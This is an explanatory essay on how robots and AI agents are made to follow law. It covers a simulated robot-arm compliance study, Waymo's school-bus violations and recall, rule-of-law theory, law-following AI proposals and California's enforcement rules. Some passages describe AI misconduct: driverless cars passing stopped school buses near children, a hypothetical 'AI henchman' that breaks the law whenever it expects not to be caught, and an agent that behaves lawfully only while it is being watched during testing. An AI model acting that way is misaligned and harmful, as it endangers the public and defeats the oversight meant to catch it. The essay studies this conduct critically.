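R3 is meant to conflict with R2. The program then treats both entering the forbidden cell and staying out of it as permitted, and R9 stops the cube. This tests how DDL handles conflicting permissions, but a lawyer who read R3 alone would misunderstand it. The rule looks like a mistake because it seems to order the cube into the cell as a punishment for having been there. "If the sign is red, the cube must not move" would be closer to what a red sign means.

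The planner has to work out the cube's position from a camera image. For each push, the system does the following:

1. It compresses the image into a list of numbers.
2. It tries out sequences of up to three pushes. A learned "world model" predicts how the numbers will change after each push.
3. A small trained program, called a probe, reads the cube's predicted position from those numbers. Another reads the colour of the sign.
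4. The legal rules determine whether the predicted position is forbidden.
5. The planner chooses a sequence, the arm makes the first push, and the process starts again.

Legal reasoning took 16.6 ms per decision and planning took 12.5 s per push, so legal reasoning added little to the delay. A robot that needs 12.5 s to plan a push would still be too slow for many jobs.

### Ignoring, pricing and obeying the law

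Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that shared the same planner and world model. The first ignored violations, while the second penalized them by adding 0.067 m to a plan's final distance from the goal for each predicted violation. The third discarded any push that it predicted would break a rule. Each agent ran 400 times, on 50 variations of each of the eight tasks.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Complied with R2 |
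|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Prices violations | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Obeys the law | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Under the full set of rules, the obeying agent complied in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the agent that ignored the law. With 400 runs each, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Although the obeying agent never chose a push that it expected to be illegal, it still broke the law in about a third of its runs.

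The agent did respond to the sign. When the cube was outside the centre, the agent moved it in after 53.5% of its decisions if a green sign permitted entry, and after 7.4% if entry was forbidden.

In the second experiment, the researchers turned the sign white at the third step and added R11 while the robot was working. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there lawfully, under a green sign. Under the repair duty, the robot moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases. The cube eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

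A fair measure of compliance would separate the 112 lawful entries from the others. In those 112 cases, the cube breaks a rule only if it stays too long, like a delivery robot whose admission the operator withdraws.

### From the world to a legal fact

Waldner and colleagues extend the idea of isomorphism, the match between a legal text and its encoding, to two further steps where meaning can be lost. The first, which they call the grounding isomorphism gap, is the difference between what is true in the world and what the robot records as a fact for its legal reasoning.

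A version of the obeying agent that received true positions from the simulator complied in 93% of runs. Relying on learned perception and prediction instead lowered compliance by 28.3 percentage points.

On average, the cube ended up 0.031 m from its predicted position, almost a quarter of a cell's width. One push in ten missed by at least 0.067 m, and one in a hundred by at least 0.190 m, which is more than a cell's width. The agent could therefore approve a push that it expected to leave the cube in a lawful cell, but the cube could end up in the centre instead.

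When the obeying agent added a safety margin by treating the cube as extending 0.04 m further than it does, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%. The agent also reached the goal more often, because it triggered the red sign less.

The margin can't grow much further on this grid. A cube passing beside the centre takes up 0.09 m of a lane 0.133 m wide, which leaves 0.043 m. If the whole cube has to stay on the grid, a margin of 0.04 m uses almost all of that space, and no margin that fits could cover an error of 0.190 m. For the largest errors, Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a range likely to contain the true value instead of a single estimate.

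Perception errors also produced duties that should never have arisen. The obeying agent's rules triggered the duty to leave the centre 129 times. The cube was there in 61 cases but not in the other 68 (53%). In those 68, the robot had to change its goal to the nearest legal cell to repair a breach it had not committed. A compliance rate doesn't show these unnecessary detours because they break no rule.

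### From a legal conclusion to a movement

Even a correct legal conclusion has to be translated into a limit on the robot's movement. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of it, and could apply throughout the movement or only where the cube comes to rest. One legal conclusion can therefore have several reasonable translations into physical terms, a problem Waldner and colleagues call the ontological isomorphism gap.

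They scored the same 400 runs of the obeying agent on R2 in four ways:

| What must stay out of the centre | Throughout the path | Only where the cube comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's midpoint | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| The cube's whole footprint | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The compliance rate therefore ranges from 65.5% to 97.8%, even though the robot's actions were the same. A manufacturer could truthfully report the higher figure and a regulator the lower one. The path scores also assume that the cube moves in a straight line between its positions before and after a push.

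The obeying agent does best on all four measures. On the strictest measure, it complies 5.8 times as often as the agent that ignores the law, but only 2.8 times as often on the most lenient.

The choice between these measures depends on the purpose of the rule. A no-parking zone restricts where a vehicle comes to rest, so driving through it is lawful. A sterile area in an operating theatre must stay free of every part of the robot at all times. Someone must decide whether the delivery robot at the staff-only gate is "inside" when its front edge crosses the boundary or only when its whole body has.

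That decision affects the robot's behaviour as well as its score. Waldner and colleagues attribute the obeying agent's failures to reach the goal mainly to the red sign, which stops the cube after an illegal entry. About a third of the runs failed, but the cube's midpoint crossed the forbidden cell in only about 5% of runs. If their explanation is right, the sign probably stopped the cube in most of the failed runs when only a corner had entered the cell.

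They recommend that each rule state the measurement its drafters intended, so that others can inspect the engineer's choice. This would be most useful before anyone builds the robot. The four scores come from rescoring finished runs, and an agent that planned around the cube's midpoint would probably have taken different paths.

### Counting decisions instead of runs

The system keeps a ledger of each legal decision, the rule that produced it and the facts it was based on. Comparing the ledger with the simulator's true positions shows whether the robot obeyed the rules in force, but the resulting figures need careful interpretation.

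In 766 of the obeying agent's decisions, the centre was forbidden and the cube was outside it. The cube entered after 57 of them, so the agent complied 92.6% of the time by this count. By the strictest measure, however, 138 of the 400 runs contained a violation. The ledger counts an entry only if the cube is in the centre at the next step, so it misses a cube that clips the centre on its way past. Each run also contains several decisions, so the agent has several chances to break the rule.

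The ledger lists 113 of the obeying agent's 129 repair duties to leave the centre, or 87.6%, as "enforced", meaning that the required state also held in the simulator. But false alarms appear to count as successes, because a cube that was never in the centre is already outside it. The results for the agent that ignored the law are consistent with this, since 58 of its 203 duties to leave were false alarms and the ledger lists 59 as enforced. If all 68 of the obeying agent's false alarms are among its 113 successes, it fulfilled only 45 of 61 real duties, or about 74%.

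The published figures are also limited to duties that the rules triggered. They don't measure how often the cube was in the centre without the robot noticing, in which case the ledger would have contained no duty to leave. An auditor should therefore examine some decisions in which no rule triggered a duty.

### How far the experiment reaches

All these results come from a simulation of one small task with about a dozen rules. The researchers locked the cube's rotation to simplify the engineering. A freely turning cube of this size can extend 0.064 m from its midpoint instead of 0.045 m, and the difference would use up about half of the 0.04 m margin. The simulator also changed the sign according to the cube's true history, so the robot never received an authorisation by mistake.

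The study didn't test a simpler planner that avoids the centre without legal reasoning, so we can't tell how much DDL contributed. Waldner and colleagues expect a further gap between simulation and physical robots, and consider trials on real machines critical. The percentages may differ for another robot, but any robot that reasons about the law from sensor data and then moves faces both gaps.

### An audit that separates five kinds of error

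After a violation, an investigator needs to know which part of the system to correct. Waldner and colleagues' ledger covers the facts, the rules and the legal conclusion. A fuller log would also keep the sensor data, the software version, the limit on movement that the planner received, the predicted result, the command and the measured movement, all with times. With such a log, an auditor can look for five kinds of error by making five comparisons:

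| Error | Comparison | Revealing entry at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | Recorded facts against independent evidence | The log says "guard waved", but the booth's camera shows a passer-by |
| **Reasoning** | The recorded conclusion against a fresh run of the same rules on the same facts | "Entry permitted", although the facts include no admission |
| **Encoding** | The rules, and the limit on movement, against the legal text | A rule that omits the 18:00 expiry, or a limit that applies only to the robot's midpoint |
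| **Capability** | The predicted result against the actual result, when the robot moved as commanded | A prediction of stopping 0.1 m before the gate, when the same braking on wet ground takes the robot 0.2 m past it |
| **Execution** | The command against the measured movement | A command to brake, followed by two seconds of unchanged wheel speed |

One violation can involve several errors. Suppose the robot mistakes a passer-by for the guard at seven in the evening, and its rules also omit the expiry of admissions at six. Correcting only one of these errors would not make the system reliable. The auditor can replay the decision with one entry corrected at a time to find out which corrections would have kept the robot outside.

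Waldner and colleagues' version with true positions is a replay of this kind, but it corrects both the cube's present position and its predicted position, so it can't show how much of the 28.3 points is due to perception and how much to capability. A version with the true present position and the learned predictions would begin to separate the two.

A robot may also violate a rule without any software error. If the log shows that the planner predicted the violation and accepted it because the penalty was low, the software worked as designed, and investigators then need to find out who set that penalty.

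The comparison for perception requires evidence that doesn't come from the robot's own conclusions. A simulator supplies the truth, but on a real road the auditor needs something like another camera. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has asked for much of the material that such an audit needs. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a letter to Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, about cars that passed stopped school buses. For each incident that was not already reportable as a crash, it demands:

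- Video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it.
- A synchronised display of the car's planned path, its speed and acceleration, and the movements it predicted for other road users.
- All video of any help from remote staff.
- A brief explanation of the decisions that led to the possible violation.

The letter also asks what criteria the car or remote staff use to decide that the car may proceed, and why Waymo believes its approach complies with each applicable law. Those answers would help identify encoding errors, which video alone can't reveal. Failing to respond fully can lead to civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

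### Waymo and stopped school buses

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident that led the agency to open an investigation on 17 October 2025. On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car without a safety operator approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side.

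On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus.
2. The software sometimes determined that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. A feature meant to keep priority vehicles moving then made the car proceed while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

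The feature was not new, but according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only after the company widely deployed a software release in mid-September that changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do. The update that Waymo installed between 5 and 17 November stopped the software from prioritising moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

On Waymo's account, two faults combined. The prediction software produced a false or irrelevant finding that the car was in the way, and the order of priorities let that finding override the duty to stay stopped. The second fault could have existed for a long time without consequences. A test of the new prediction software alone might not have revealed it, so engineers need to retest legal behaviour even after changing a component that contains no legal rules. The recall report contains no independent finding by NHTSA, and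 it doesn't show whether the priorities were explicit rules or part of some other decision method.

#### The answer "No"

The update did not end the incidents. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that it had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district by letter that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

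That can't explain a case from 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates transport accidents, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with its red lights on and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

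The bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, so investigators had evidence from outside the car. The record shows that the agent's answer was false and that the car moved off after receiving it. In the audit's terms, a human supplied a false fact, which is a different fault from the one Waymo described in the recall.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or whether the car's own sensors had already detected the signals. The wording of the question may also matter, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are not active. Asking two separate questions would give a clearer log and might prevent some mistakes.

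The agent's answer also didn't change what the law required. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice, and Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped whatever an adviser tells them. A safer design might prevent the car from proceeding on one person's answer when its sensors detect a stop arm, although the car would then sometimes wait behind a bus whose signal had jammed.

#### Whether the update worked

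In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes.

This shows that the update didn't solve the whole problem. It doesn't show that the update failed to correct the fault in the recall, because later incidents may have had other causes, as the one in January appears to have had. It also doesn't show that violations became more frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the new inquiry, so most of the incidents could have happened in the longer period even at a much lower rate.

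The public can't calculate the rate from the available counts. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an unsigned blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that NHTSA marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo told CBS News in January that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters every week and performed better than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). It didn't give a violation rate for its cars or for human drivers.

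Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure of compliance, because someone has to notice a violation and decide to cite it. Waymo's recall report lists an uncited case from 22 September 2025, in which a car drove on before a bus had retracted its stop arm. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number and a complete count of violations would show how often the cars break the rule.

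## Judging whether a rule-following robot respects the rule of law

Even a reliable violation rate for Waymo's cars would not show whether a parent, a bus driver or a court could find out what rules the cars follow and challenge them. The rule of law sets standards for the rules themselves as well as for those who follow them. A manufacturer that turns a statute into software, choosing the thresholds and priorities itself, is in effect making rules too.

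### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes a king who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways. The failures correspond to eight requirements: rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey, stable, and applied as announced. According to *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, a study from the COHUBICOL research project on computational law, Anglo-American philosophers often equate the rule of law with conditions like these and an independent judiciary.

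Fuller had legislators and officials in mind, but an assessor can apply the same requirements to a robot's encoded rules:

| Requirement | Question for the assessor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General | Does the robot treat people in the same position alike? | The rule set, and paired tests that change only who the person is |
| Public | Can the people affected find out the rules, including thresholds and rankings? | A plain-language version, checked against the code |
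| Prospective | Does the robot judge each act by the rules in force at the time? | Logged rule versions for decisions just before and after a change |
| Clear | Would two competent readers expect the same action from a rule? | Separate predictions by lawyers and users for borderline cases |
| Consistent | Can any set of facts produce conflicting duties with no ranking between them? | A check of the rules against every combination of sensed facts |
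| Possible to obey | Can the robot, and anyone it gives orders to, comply in time? | The capability model, braking tests, and trials with people who move slowly |
| Stable | How often do the rules or their effects change? | The release history, and the same legal tests repeated on every release |
| Applied as announced | Does the robot do what its published rules require? | Logs compared with independent evidence, such as a bus's own cameras |

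The question about stability has to cover effects because a robot's behaviour can change while the rule stays the same. According to Waymo, this happened after the software release that led to its recall.

Whether rules are prospective matters when a rule changes while the robot is working, as happened with Waldner and colleagues' robot arm. Software that applied the new rule to earlier, lawful entries would record breaches that never happened.

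An assessor shouldn't add up the answers to get a score. Fuller held that a total failure on any one requirement leaves something that isn't a legal system, so seven good answers can't make up for rules that are entirely secret. A robot trained only on rewards may have no explicit rules to publish, in which case the assessor can test its conduct but can't answer the questions about publicity and clarity. Hart objected that rules can meet all eight requirements and still be wicked. For example, a care home could publish a clear, stable rule that its robots wake every resident at four in the morning.

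### MacIntosh's case for impartial machines

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that machines could serve the rule of law better than people do. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, starts from weapons but extends the argument to making, administering and enforcing law in general:

1. The rule of law aims to have people live by principles applied impartially, for the benefit of all.
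2. The people who administer law are partial, weak-willed and easily tired, and they can't work out everything their principles imply.
3. Engineers could build machines without these failings.
4. The values behind the rule of law therefore require us to automate it as far as possible.

MacIntosh considers a state that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use the weapons for revenge. He suggests that autonomous weapons programmed by the outside state might be more just and temperate. He accepts that fallible people would design such machines, but says they could work away from the pressure of events, while colleagues checked for bias and interest groups gave their views. He also argues that, since we keep courts and police despite their mistakes, a machine only has to do a given job at least as well as the people who do it now.

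Working at leisure removes anger and fatigue but not self-interest. A maker could still choose a ranking that protects it from blame, like the one Censi and colleagues tested, and a planner would apply it to everyone without adding bias. A self-serving ranking affects every vehicle that uses it, while a prejudiced guard affects one gate during one shift. But a company can correct a whole fleet with one update, which no one can do with a force of prejudiced guards.

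Encoding errors like those Zin and colleagues found weaken the third premise further. If the encoding omits an exception, the machine will deny that exception to everybody equally, but the legislature or court that made it didn't intend that.

MacIntosh points out that the perceptual skills people share with animals are the hardest to automate, and that the "higher" functions behind law are easier. This fits the results of Waldner and colleagues, whose agent complied far more often when it received true positions. A robot that perceives some people less accurately than others will apply an impartial rule unevenly. For example, if its camera recognises adults more reliably than children, a rule to stop for pedestrians will protect adults better than children.

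#### A judge that tosses a coin

Open texture is a harder problem for the argument. MacIntosh addresses it by distinguishing a "rote" conception of law, the literal application of unambiguous rules, from a "deliberation" conception, in which people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they apply. He thinks machines could manage even deliberation. His imagined machine judge picks at random among the interpretations the parties offer, then searches past cases for an argument to support its choice. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. MacIntosh says we might find the verdict perfectly plausible if we didn't know about the random choice. Human judges, as he describes them, also settle on a reading first and justify it afterwards.

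A machine that chooses at random among defensible arguments could give opposite verdicts in two identical cases, which would make it little better than a biased judge. It could treat its first verdict as a precedent, but then one random choice would bind everyone who came later. Having the better of two defensible arguments would not help a party, because both would have the same chance of being chosen. Random choice would also be dangerous on the road, since two cars that chose different readings of a give-way rule could collide.

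The argument is most convincing for work that MacIntosh considers suitable for machines on either conception, such as parking enforcement. The rule is usually clear, a camera can establish most of the facts, and the city can refund a mistaken fine. A machine that tickets the mayor's car like any other would strengthen the rule of law.

### What a built-in rule can foreclose

COHUBICOL bases the opposing argument on the medium in which law exists. Printed law travels far from its authors, who can't control how readers will understand it. Readers therefore have to interpret it, and they will disagree. Their disagreement makes it possible to contest a legal decision and creates a need for an independent court to settle the matter. The study claims only that printing made these institutions possible, not that it caused the rule of law. If law moves into code, we can't assume that the same protection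 will come with it.

The study adopts the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's view that a law nobody can disobey is really discipline, management or administration. It adds that the same is true of a norm that nobody can contest in court. On this view, law is a practice of argument, and applying logic or statistics can't replace it.

A visitor can walk past a sign at the gate and argue later that an old right of way crosses the site, but a robot that blocks the road takes away that choice. Robots that only restrain themselves can also stop people from arguing their case. When a rehabilitation system blocks a session because it has no record of consent, a patient who signed a paper form may have no way to tell it.

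COHUBICOL distinguishes two design aims. "Legal by design" means translating norms into a system so that compliance becomes automatic. "Legal protection by design" means building in the protection that fundamental rights and independent courts provide, with democratic participation and a practical way to contest what the system does. Most methods for making a planner obey norms serve the first aim.

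#### Whether logs keep the argument open

A defender of encoded rules can reply that good records make a robot's decisions easier to contest. Suppose a robot records the facts, the version of the rule and the threshold that led it to refuse a visitor, which a human guard rarely does. The visitor's lawyer can then identify the exact line that encodes the law incorrectly. If a court agrees, the maker can correct the line and rerun old decisions to find other people whom the robot wrongly refused.

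This is a good answer to the claim that code can't be open to interpretation, but it works only if the robot's conclusion remains a legal claim that a court can reject. If the conclusion cancels a contract or ends a right of access, the person affected has already lost something and has to contest the decision to get it back.

Even excellent records come too late for some people. A court can't restore a missed dose of medicine, so a patient needs someone with the authority to overrule the robot at the time. Others may be unable to get the records. NHTSA can demand Waymo's video under threat of penalties, but a pedestrian may not even know that a robot made a decision about her, let alone have its log.

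Records also don't show that the person who chose a threshold had any right to choose it. Legislatures and agencies have to follow procedures, and people can sue if those procedures aren't followed. The Teamsters (2026), a trade union, report that their California branch sued to have the state's regulations on testing heavy driverless trucks repealed, arguing that the process behind them was fundamentally flawed. A manufacturer can change a vehicle's following distance in an internal meeting, and there is no comparable procedure for outsiders to challenge.

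### When a robot should break a rule

MacIntosh doesn't want blind obedience either. He argues that anyone who understands law knows that it is sometimes right to break it, and he doubts that the law already contains an exception for every such case. Suppose again that someone has collapsed behind the staff-only gate, and the delivery robot outside has a defibrillator. If the guard doesn't answer, few people would want the robot to wait.

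The site's operator could authorise this in advance by adding a rule to the two that already govern the gate:

- r₃: Collapsed ∧ NoAnswer ⇒P Inside
- r₃ > r₁

The robot then breaks no rule by entering. The operator can waive the duty to stay out because that duty is owed to the operator. The operator can't waive a traffic law, which only a legislature or a body it has authorized can change. The robot's maker can't waive either rule, and if the maker added r₃ on its own initiative, the software would wrongly record a breach as permitted.

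Many legal systems excuse or justify a breach that was necessary to prevent a greater harm. A court considers this defence afterwards, usually based on the circumstances at the time, so it suits a driver who swerves in an emergency better than a manufacturer that plans the breach in advance. A planned exception is itself a general rule, so Fuller's requirement that rules be made public applies to it.

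The robot also has to recognise an emergency. In a hypothetical example, someone has collapsed on 10 of every 100,000 visits. The robot recognises all ten but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other visits. It would push through the gate about 110 times, about 100 of them without justification. That many unjustified entries might be acceptable at an office car park but not at a sterile ward. A narrow exception could require the robot to call a person first, enter only as far as necessary and report the entry at once.

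Emergency powers can also create new duties. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles announced rules that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles by electronic message. Manufacturers then have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave. If a car can leave only by driving against traffic, its designer needs to know in advance whether the message also lifts the ban on driving the wrong way.

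### Law-following AI

The duties discussed so far belong to people and companies, even when a machine carries them out. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents, meaning software that can do computer-based tasks as well as a human expert. It excludes robots as a separate field, so applying the proposal to a delivery robot goes beyond its argument.

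O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following agent refuses illegal instructions. An "AI henchman" breaks the law for its user whenever it expects to get away with it, and otherwise obeys the law to keep its user out of trouble. Making users and developers liable for their agents' wrongs gives henchmen a reason to obey the law, but only where someone is likely to detect the wrong and win a case. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about government, where immunity often protects officials and the state. They want software that replaces human officials to refuse unlawful orders, as a human official may.

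Unlike most researchers who work on robots, they reject hard-coding a small set of formal rules, because current AI systems can already read and reason about statutes with some reliability. Future agents could look up the applicable law, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The law would treat such an agent as a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have any rights and isn't a legal person. In high-stakes settings, anyone deploying an agent might first have to show that it follows the law.

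The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues is more modest than its name suggests. They give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and are unsure which other laws should count. They are also open to letting an agent take actions that may be illegal. Someone would have to decide how much legal risk the agent could take, which again raises the question of who may authorise a breach.

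One objection is that a machine can't meaningfully have duties. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipate the charge of anthropomorphism and reply that an agent able to understand a law and try to comply can reasonably be required to do so. But an agent without property can't pay damages, and a company that designed an agent poorly might try to blame the agent. Developers and users therefore need to be liable too, and O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to that liability.

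*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both the legal status of AI actors and whether it is technically feasible to make AI follow the law. Feasibility seems the harder problem, because a test before deployment shows only how an agent behaves during the test, and even an agent willing to break the law for its principal has a motive to obey while someone is watching.

Another objection is that the law is the wrong thing to aim for. A critic argued this in a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, part of the series of posts in which O'Keefe first presented the idea, saying that an AI built to follow human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that he had never proposed following every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously obeyed the law than among ones that ignored it. His later article adds that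 democratically enacted laws have a legitimacy that a developer's choice of values lacks.

An agent that reads the statute directly also has more difficulty passing Fuller's test. *Confidently Wrong* found that updates can change a language model's legal errors, so such an agent could interpret an unchanged law differently overnight, and a lawyer would find no edited rule to explain the change. Having the agent record its interpretation in a fixed, reviewable form before acting would reduce the problem, but would also remove some of the flexibility that makes the proposal attractive.

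These disagreements remain unresolved. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

### California's notices of noncompliance

California holds the manufacturer responsible when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Until July 2026, police there could ticket only human drivers for moving violations. When officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn, they had nobody to ticket, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

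Assembly Bill 1777 created a substitute, the notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. It could not take effect until the DMV issued regulations, which the department adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, gives 1 July 2026 as the effective date. The procedure has four steps:

1. A police officer sees an apparent violation while the automated system is driving. The notice has to identify the violation and its date, time and location, according to the summary of the bill published by CalMatters.
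2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, hands it to the manufacturer's representative at the scene, or sends it to the manufacturer.
3. The manufacturer forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The deadline is 24 hours if the officer has asked for priority review because the car appeared to put other people at risk.
4. The DMV investigates and decides what correction is needed, if any. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a DMV statement reported by The Washington Times (2026).

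A manufacturer that misses the deadline in the third step can also lose its permit.

The consequences the DMV describes for these notices affect the company's permit, although news reports often call the notices tickets. An earlier version of the bill relied on traffic courts. The Judicial Council of California opposed that version in a letter to the state senate, *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024), calling the traffic court solution "not operationally viable".

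Under California's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened or whether it happened at all. The people the car endangered have no part in the four steps. They depend on an officer having seen the violation, and the DMV then receives the notice through the company it concerns. An assessor applying COHUBICOL's test would also want to know who can ask a court to review the department's decision.

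Still, the procedure puts responsibility on the party that can change the software. It also gives investigators a time and place to look up in the car's log, so they can begin to tell an error of perception from an error in the rules.

The DMV can also act against a manufacturer because of a pattern of incidents. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the department cited repeated incursions of this kind despite earlier corrective action. Another incident involved police officers slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The restriction will stay in force until there is enough evidence that the cars can drive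 safely on freeways, according to *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Neither report links the order to a notice of noncompliance, so the order doesn't show how well the new procedure works.
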